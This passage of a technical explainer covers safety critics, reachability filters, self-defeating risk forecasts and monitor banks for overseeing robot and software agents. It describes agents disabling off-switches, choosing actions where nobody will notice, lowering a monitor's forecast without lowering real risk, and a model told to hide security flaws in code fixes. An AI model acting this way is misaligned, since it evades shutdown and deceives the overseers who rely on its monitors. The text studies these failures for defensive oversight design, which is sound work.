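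The critic's predictions depend on its target policy, which is the behaviour it assumes will follow an action. If the critic learns from data in which a robot steps carefully onto a narrow bridge and then behaves randomly, it will predict that even the careful step is likely to end in a fall. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on the behaviour of the filtered policy, so that it predicts how likely a violation is if the filter stays on. Because the filter uses the critic and the critic predicts the filtered behaviour, the researchers train both together.

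The agent first practises in a setting where failures are acceptable, then learns a harder task with the filter in place. In a simple navigation task with two lava pits, it fell in about 1% of the time while learning. A simulated four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell about 5% of the time, a third as often as one without a filter. While learning to turn a cube, a simulated hand with the filter dropped it less often than with any other method tested. An unfiltered agent turned the cube better but dropped it more often.

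In the navigation task, the agent took the long way around the pits when the threshold ε was 0.05 and crossed the narrow strip between them when it was 0.2. An overseer can therefore trade speed for safety by adjusting ε, provided the estimates are accurate.

### What a threshold of 0.05 would mean

A discount makes the threshold easy to misread. With a discount of 0.99, an agent that is certain to fail in exactly 299 steps has a value of 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495, which is below a threshold of 0.05, so the agent passes the check.

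Two limits do hold if the critic is exactly right. The expected time to failure is at least

E[T] ≥ ln(1/ε) / ln(1/γ)

which is about 298 steps for ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99. This follows because γᵀ is a convex function of T, so its average can't be smaller than its value at the average T. The chance of failure within k steps is also at most ε/γᵏ, since every failure within k steps contributes at least γᵏ to the value. For 50 steps, that is 0.05/0.605, or about 8%.

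As with the server agent's hitting times, a long average can hide early failures, so an overseer usually learns more from the limit for 50 steps.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the filtered agent stays within its risk threshold throughout learning, but the proof needs four assumptions that they do not make in their experiments:

- The critic's estimates are exactly right for every state and action it has experienced.
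- Any action that can lead directly to an unsafe state does so with a probability above ε.
- The practice data cover every state and action that comes up later.
- Every safe state has some action that can lead to another safe state.

The first and third conditions are hard to meet with a neural network because it has to generalise from limited data. The second rules out the very rare accidents that an overseer may worry about most. The fourth may fail for a robot already falling.

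Filtering also makes errors in the estimates more dangerous. Suppose a filter permits actions with an estimated risk below 0.05, and it considers 100 actions that all have a true risk of 0.10. If the errors in its estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, each action has only about a 5% chance of being permitted, but the chance that at least one is permitted is over 99%. The permitted actions are the ones whose risk was underestimated most. Errors for similar actions are usually related, which reduces the effect, but considering more actions still makes it more likely that the filter wrongly permits one.

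### Overestimating risk on purpose

One defence is to train the critic to overestimate risk. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds a training term that raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. The two effects roughly cancel for familiar actions, but the estimated risk is too high for actions that the policy favours and the data rarely contain.

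This helps because the critic is most cautious where it has the least evidence. Doubling every estimate instead would have the same effect as halving the threshold. In the example with 100 actions, an overestimate of 0.06 for all of them would cut the chance that one gets through from over 99% to about 1%.

The filter's threshold also responds to recent accidents:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate)

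where χ (chi) is the highest acceptable chance of failure per episode. If γ is 0.99, χ is 0.03 and the recent failure rate is 0.01, then ε is 0.0002. When failures rise above χ, ε becomes negative. No estimated probability can then pass, so the filter falls back on the action with the lowest estimate.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, including driving around traps and pushing a block without toppling it. It had up to 50% fewer failures during training than earlier methods and performed as well or better. Stricter limits led to fewer failures but slower learning.

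Even with the limit set to 0, the agent failed quite a few times early on, when the critic was still inaccurate. Failures became much rarer after about 500 episodes. Some are unavoidable in this design, because the critic can't predict danger until the agent has failed a few times. An overseer of a deployed agent would want those first failures to happen in a simulator or sandbox.

### Asking whether the agent can still stay safe

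The critics above predict what will happen under a particular policy. *Reachability* methods, from control theory, test whether any policy could still avoid an unsafe state. The safe set described earlier is based on this idea.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, learn such a value for robots with many joints. They describe danger with a number h that is positive in unsafe states and grows with the severity of the violation. The critic estimates the highest h that the robot will reach if it takes a given action and then does everything possible to keep h low:

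Q(s, a) = max{ h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

For example, suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from a person, and h is 0.5 minus the distance in metres. If the best available movements would put it 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 metres away, the highest h is −0.1, so the robot can stay safe with ten centimetres to spare.

This is a what-if question, like whether the server agent could still stop safely, so it complements a breach forecast. For example, a careless robot may be likely to hit someone even though it still has plenty of room to stop.

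Sampling actions becomes impractical when a robot has dozens of joints, so FAITH instead trains a second network to make the smallest change to an action that brings the estimated danger below 0. The agent's policy trains with this filter on and learns to do its task within the limits. The policy's reward does not include safety, so the two goals do not conflict during its training.

A simulated humanoid with 29 joints had to walk while staying clear of a protected region. With the filter, its safety rate was 99.95%, and it kept 97% of the reward it earned without one. When no safe action exists, for example after a hard push, the same filter searches for the action with the lowest predicted peak harm. In these cases, the robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the region. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the policies on a physical Unitree G1 robot.

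They say the critic gives a practical estimate, not a formal certificate. Their equations assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. They also train it with a discount, which can change the answer even if the network learns perfectly. Their proof that the filter reduces performance no more than safety requires assumes a perfect filter, which the learned one only approximates.

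### Filters for software agents

These filters were all built for robots, but a filter could check a software agent's commands in much the same way. Its false alarms would interrupt the agent directly. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless commands, a run of 200 such commands has an 87% chance of at least one needless block. Frequent needless blocks may cause the agent to fail at ordinary work, and its users may turn the filter off.

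Unlike a robot that is about to fall, a software agent can often stop and wait, which gives the filter a safe action when every proposed command looks dangerous. But pausing halfway through a database update may leave the data in a worse state than finishing or never starting, so the critic would need to predict the risk of stopping as well as the risk of going on.

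## How acting on predictions changes what they predict

Pausing the agent or blocking a command changes what happens next, and therefore the log that the demons learn from. The mildest effect is distorted data. If the forecasts enter the agent's reward, the agent gains a reason to influence them. An agent that can model its monitor may have such a reason even if the forecasts don't enter its reward.

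### Prevented breaches look like false alarms

Suppose the server agent starts 1,000 large jobs a month with its memory nearly full, and 30% of them will breach the limit if nobody responds. As in the earlier table, a breach takes 500 minutes of staff time, a pause takes 50 and prevents the breach, and the overseer pauses the agent when the forecast exceeds 0.16. At the end of each month, the overseer retrains the demon on that month's log.

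| Month | Forecast | Response | Breaches | Forecast after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | Pause | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | None | 300 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | Pause | 0 | 0 |

In the first month the demon's predictions are exactly right, but the log contains 1,000 warnings and no breaches, because the pauses prevented them. After retraining on this log, the demon predicts that these jobs are harmless. The pauses stop, and 150,000 minutes are lost to breaches in the second month. Pausing every time would have taken 50,000.

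*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) describes the same error in medicine. If a risk score shows that a drug makes emergency admission more likely, doctors take patients off the drug and fewer of them are admitted. A new score fitted to the original prescriptions and the eventual outcomes would underestimate the drug's danger.

Accuracy after deployment is also a poor guide to whether the warnings help. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) works out what a change in AUROC means once people act on a model, for a simple case with one yes-or-no risk factor. If nobody intervened before and people now intervene in high-risk cases, a fall in AUROC means the interventions helped. If people used to intervene in every case and now do so only in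 high-risk ones, the same fall means the change did harm. The paper also proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nothing, so it was no use for making decisions.

A response can also cause the failure it should prevent. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict when language-model agents would fail, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its text. On one set of questions, every version of this response cut one agent's success rate from 64% to below 39%. If p is the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failing runs that intervention rescues and d the share of successful runs that it ruins, intervening helps only when

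p > d / (r + d)

In a pilot with simulated household tasks, intervening on another agent rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and ruined about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d). Intervention could therefore help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and intervention helped a little. Retraining a predictor on the ruined runs would make it more confident in its warnings, because those warnings were followed by failures.

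### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the general problem its name. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ be the loss, a measure of prediction error. A model is *performatively stable* if

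θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over data Z from D(θ*)

In words, retraining a stable model on the data it has produced gives the same model back.

In the table above, no stable forecast exists. Any forecast above 0.16 leads to no breaches, any forecast of 0.16 or below leads to 300, and neither result matches the forecast that produced it. Perdomo and colleagues give an almost identical example, in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

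Forecasts can settle if people respond to them gradually. Suppose people step up their checks as the forecast f rises, and this prevents a share 2f of the breaches. Each retraining then gives a new forecast of 0.30 × (1 − 2f), so the forecasts run 0.30, 0.12, 0.23, 0.16 and so on, and settle at about 0.19. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when ε < γ/β, where ε is how strongly the data react to a change in the model, γ is the least curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the loss's slope changes. With squared error, γ and β are equal in this example and ε is 0.6, so the condition holds. A hard threshold violates the condition because a tiny change in the forecast can switch the response on or off.

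The stable forecast of 0.19 correctly predicts what will happen given the checks it prompts. But an overseer who reads it as the risk of leaving the agent unchecked will be wrong by more than a third.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) showed that randomising between models restores stability even with a hard threshold. The models can come from any learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. In the server example, an overseer could choose at random between a forecast just above 0.16 and one just below it, using the lower one 53% of the time. The breach rate would then be 0.16, and no other fixed forecast would do better on the resulting data. Retraining on all past months rather than only the latest has a similar effect, because the forecast hovers around the threshold.

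That arrangement is stable but bad for the server. It loses about 103 minutes per job, compared with 50 for pausing every time. Stability only means that the forecaster is fitted to the data its forecasts produce, and those forecasts may still be inaccurate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining converges to the model with the highest *performative risk*, which is a model's average loss on the data that it produces itself. Even the lowest performative risk would not guarantee few breaches, since a forecaster can score well by making failures predictable.

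### Measuring the risk without a response

A better target for the server's demon is the chance of a breach if nobody responds. Adding the response to the demon's inputs is not enough to estimate this. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) gives the example of a woman with raised blood pressure. An ordinary model estimated her risk at 17.68% with medication and 15.32% without it, presumably because doctors prescribe the medication to people who are already at higher risk. A model that accounted for the effect of treatment estimated 12.79% with medication and 17.25% without it.

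Off-policy learning can't answer this what-if question if the overseer always pauses above 0.16, because the importance ratio then divides by a probability of zero. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, describe the same problem in hospitals that assign help by a fixed cut-off. A randomised control group removes the problem, and they show how to reweight the treated group's data so that it can be used too.

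The server's overseer could skip the pause for a random 5% of warnings. That gives 50 unpaused jobs a month, of which about 15 will breach the limit. With 50 jobs, the estimated risk will typically be within 0.065 of the true 0.30. Skipping these pauses raises the time lost that month from 50,000 minutes to 55,000. This is little compared with the time lost in a month of 300 breaches, but skipping pauses would be indefensible if a breach destroyed people's data. Where feasible, a sandbox run avoids the damage.

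Changing the threshold for acting on a prediction also provides some evidence of the action's effect. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025), a patient with a predicted risk of 12% might receive treatment while the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. Comparing similar patients on either side of the threshold gives an estimate of the treatment's effect. The method assumes that nobody can manipulate which side they fall on, but an agent that knows how the forecast works might be able to.

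When it isn't safe to withhold the response to a warning, people can review a sample of warnings and judge what would have happened without the response. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine whether anyone observes a recovery. It tests predictions for the uncertain cases against experts' guesses, and keeps those cases separate from the ones with known outcomes. An overseer should also separate the two, because a reviewer's guess is weaker evidence than a breach recorded in the log.

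Reviewers should not know the forecast, or they may just go along with it. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a study of unauthorised actions by agents, an annotator checked 235 of the agents' reports against the logs without seeing which experimental condition each came from or how a judge had labelled it. Without this blind check, a difference in the judge's errors between conditions could have looked like an effect of the intervention.

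### Failures that disappear as the agent improves

Failures can also vanish from the log because the agent gets better. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) studied language models that write programs for processing heart recordings, along with a checker that predicts whether each program stays within its time and memory limits. After the models were trained further, their programs rarely broke the limits. Cieślak and Łubiński then retrained the checker on these new programs, with correct labels. In the worst of four settings, its AUROC on programs from before the models' further training fell from 1.00 to 0.77, because the new programs included too few failures for it to keep recognizing them. Mixing in an equal number of old programs kept the AUROC at 1.00 in all four settings.

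An overseer can use the same remedy for a bank by keeping old breaches in the training data. The demon can then still learn from past failures, but it gets no examples of new ones. The old breaches are also overrepresented, so the overseer has to weight them correctly for the forecast to remain a probability.

### Putting a bank of value functions into the reward

In all of these cases, people act on the predictions and the agent pursues its original reward. A designer can also make the predictions part of that reward. The best-known example is *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed as a way to avoid harmful side effects that nobody thought to list.

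The agent learns a bank of auxiliary value functions, each for a different reward function Rᵢ. The value Qᵢ(s, a) is the return that the agent could obtain on Rᵢ if it took action a and then pursued Rᵢ as well as possible. In Horde's terms, each is a control demon. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent receives

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

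Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where λ sets how cautious the agent should be. For example, suppose three auxiliary values are 10, 6 and 4 if a robot does nothing, and 10, 1 and 4 if it pushes a crate into a corner. The penalty is 5 and the scale is 20, so with λ = 0.67 the push costs the robot about 0.17 of reward.

Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. The agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a vase it had rescued back on a conveyor belt, or stop a pallet from reaching a person. An ordinary agent caused the first three side effects. An AUP agent that planned ahead with a perfect model avoided all five, although its auxiliary rewards were random and contained no information about crates or people. In one set of tests, a simpler version needed only five random rewards. Random rewards can work because an irreversible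 change tends to affect many goals at once.

These worlds are tiny, and random rewards may be less useful in a large world, where most of them could concern things nobody cares about. Turner and colleagues speculate that a few rewards related to the agent's work would be enough there.

The formula penalises the agent for becoming more capable as well as for losing options, because otherwise the agent could escape shutdown without penalty. A switched-off agent can't pursue any goal, so escaping shutdown raises its auxiliary values. When a version of the formula penalised only decreases in those values, the agent disabled its off-switch.

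Comparing one action with doing nothing for one step can miss a delayed effect. Suppose the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and one auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. If the agent does nothing now, it could still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now changes the auxiliary value by only 1. With the discount of 0.996 used in the tests, the true difference in auxiliary value between staying on and shutting down is 250. The model-free version of AUP failed this test. The planning version passed because it compared futures several steps long, but that requires an accurate model.

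AUP also needs a safe way of doing nothing, which a robot carrying a hot pan may not have. To choose λ, Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent becomes useful.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP to language-model agents. They replaced the auxiliary values with scores from outside overseers, and "doing nothing" with a cautious baseline action. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the total change in the scores. After each action it updates λ:

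λ ← λ + η(loss − α)

Here α is the acceptable rate of harm and η is a step size. The system becomes more cautious after harm and gradually less cautious after harmless actions. If the baseline is always harmless and the overseers' scores always distinguish other actions from it, the long-run rate of harm provably falls to α or below, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each of 300 software problems, and half the time it had instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten calls to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each fix. Always taking the most thorough fix solved 29% of the problems but let in flaws 55% of the time. With α at 0.05, the flaw rate was 5.0%, but the system solved only 14.3% of the problems, barely more than the 12% from always taking the minimal fix. In a text adventure game, by contrast,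 ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

The controller has to find out whether each action did harm, and an overseer often can't. Overman and Bayati also say that methods that control a long-run rate are poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. For oversight, one advantage of the controller over the original AUP is that it uses the scores to choose actions without training the agent on them, so the agent does not learn how to satisfy the overseers.

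### Penalising predicted intervention

A demon that predicts when people will step in looks like a convenient source of penalties, because people usually object to things for a reason. Suppose the server agent has three ways to run a job, and the designer subtracts 20 times the predicted chance of an intervention:

| Option | Task reward | Chance of intervention | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
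| Check the memory first | 8 | 0.02 | 7.6 |
| Start at once | 10 | 0.30 | 4.0 |
| Start at once, where nobody is likely to notice | 9.9 | 0.01 | 9.7 |

The agent starts at once with or without the penalty, but the penalty makes it avoid being noticed, so people no longer see the problem. If the third option did not exist, the penalty would have worked as intended and the agent would have checked its memory.

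The penalty rewards anything that makes an intervention less likely, whether or not it removes the reason for intervening. A more accurate demon would not help, because every forecast in the table is already correct. Penalising the breach itself would remove this particular incentive, provided the overseer can detect breaches that nobody stopped. Because of the flaws in intervention records described earlier, the agent would also learn to avoid harmless actions that people happen to interrupt.

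### Interruptions that the agent does not learn from

An agent can learn to avoid interruptions even without an explicit penalty, because an interrupted task earns less reward. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) studies how to prevent this. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) sets out their definition and extends it to several agents learning together. At each step, an *interruption policy* may take over from the agent's own policy. The probability that it can do so starts below 1 and rises toward 1 over time, so that the agent can explore. The agent is *safely interruptible* if the policy it learns with interruptions would, in the long run, be the best one without them.

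Suppose the agent can choose job A, which earns 10 if it finishes, or job B, which earns 7. People stop A halfway through in half of its runs, and those runs earn nothing. An agent that averages its actual earnings values A at 5 and learns to prefer B. Q-learning, the off-policy method on which DQN builds, treats the stop as an action the agent took, and updates the value of choosing A toward the best action available at the halfway point. Continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, so A keeps its value of 10.

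Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible if it explores enough. But if the designer records the stop as A ending by itself with no reward, even Q-learning will lower its estimate of A's value.

One drawback of safe interruptibility is that the agent does not learn from interruptions what people objected to, so somebody has to correct its reward separately. The overseer can still train a demon on the interruptions, as long as the demon's forecasts stay out of the agent's reward. The definition also covers only what the agent learns to do, so it does not rule out an agent that already understands that people can stop it and plans accordingly.

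### When the agent can model its monitor

Such an agent may also understand how the bank works. If a forecast above 0.16 leads to a pause that delays the task, the agent has a reason to keep the forecast below 0.16. It might do this by making a breach less likely, which is what the overseer wants, or by lowering the forecast without changing the risk of a breach. The overseer would see the same low forecast in both cases.

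Training an agent against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, and the resulting error can be large. In an experiment by Cieślak and Łubiński, a program generated engine designs with no bounds on their dimensions, and a learned critic scored them. The critic gave the designs a 0.9999 chance of being feasible, but only 1.8% of them were. Optimising for the critic's score produced this error even though the program was not an agent and had no intent to deceive.

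### Keeping the bank out of training

The simplest protection is to keep the forecasts out of the agent's inputs, its reward and its training data. A low forecast then remains some evidence of low danger, because nothing has rewarded the agent for producing it. But the overseer can't then use the same predictions to make the agent safer. For example, an agent that can't see a rising breach forecast can't free memory in response, so the overseer has to pause it repeatedly for a problem the agent could have fixed.

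Complete separation is also difficult. If pauses reduce the agent's reward and the agent learns from them, the forecast indirectly affects its training. Safe interruptibility is one way to prevent this. Developers can also break the separation by testing many versions of an agent and releasing the one with the lowest forecast risk. This favours versions whose risk the bank underestimates, just as a filter does when it chooses among many actions.

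Letting the agent use the bank gives up this independence in exchange for better behaviour. Some designs require the agent to use its predictions, such as the embedded self-prediction model, which chooses actions by their predicted consequences. Sharing forecasts with the agent makes most sense for things like memory use, where the overseer can quickly check them against measured outcomes and notice any errors. It makes least sense for human intervention or hidden misconduct, where the forecast may be the only evidence.

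Training can also aim to make an agent easier to monitor. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) studies this for the written reasoning of language models. Its analysis separates the verifier that checks the final answer from the monitor that reads the reasoning, so researchers can measure whether the monitor detects an influence on the answer without relying on the monitor's own verdict. An overseer who trains an agent with a bank needs a similar outside check and should repeat it after each round of training, since even training models to predict themselves changed how some of them behaved.

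A compromise is to build two banks. The agent can use one, for instance to decide when to slow down, while the overseer withholds the other and trains it on different inputs. If the agent's own bank predicts falling risk and the withheld one does not, the agent may have learned to lower the first bank's predictions without lowering the risk. The comparison won't reveal this if both banks miss the same problems. The withheld bank also becomes less independent each time developers change the agent in response to its predictions, so they should save it for deciding whether to deploy or stop the agent, and use other tests for routine tuning.
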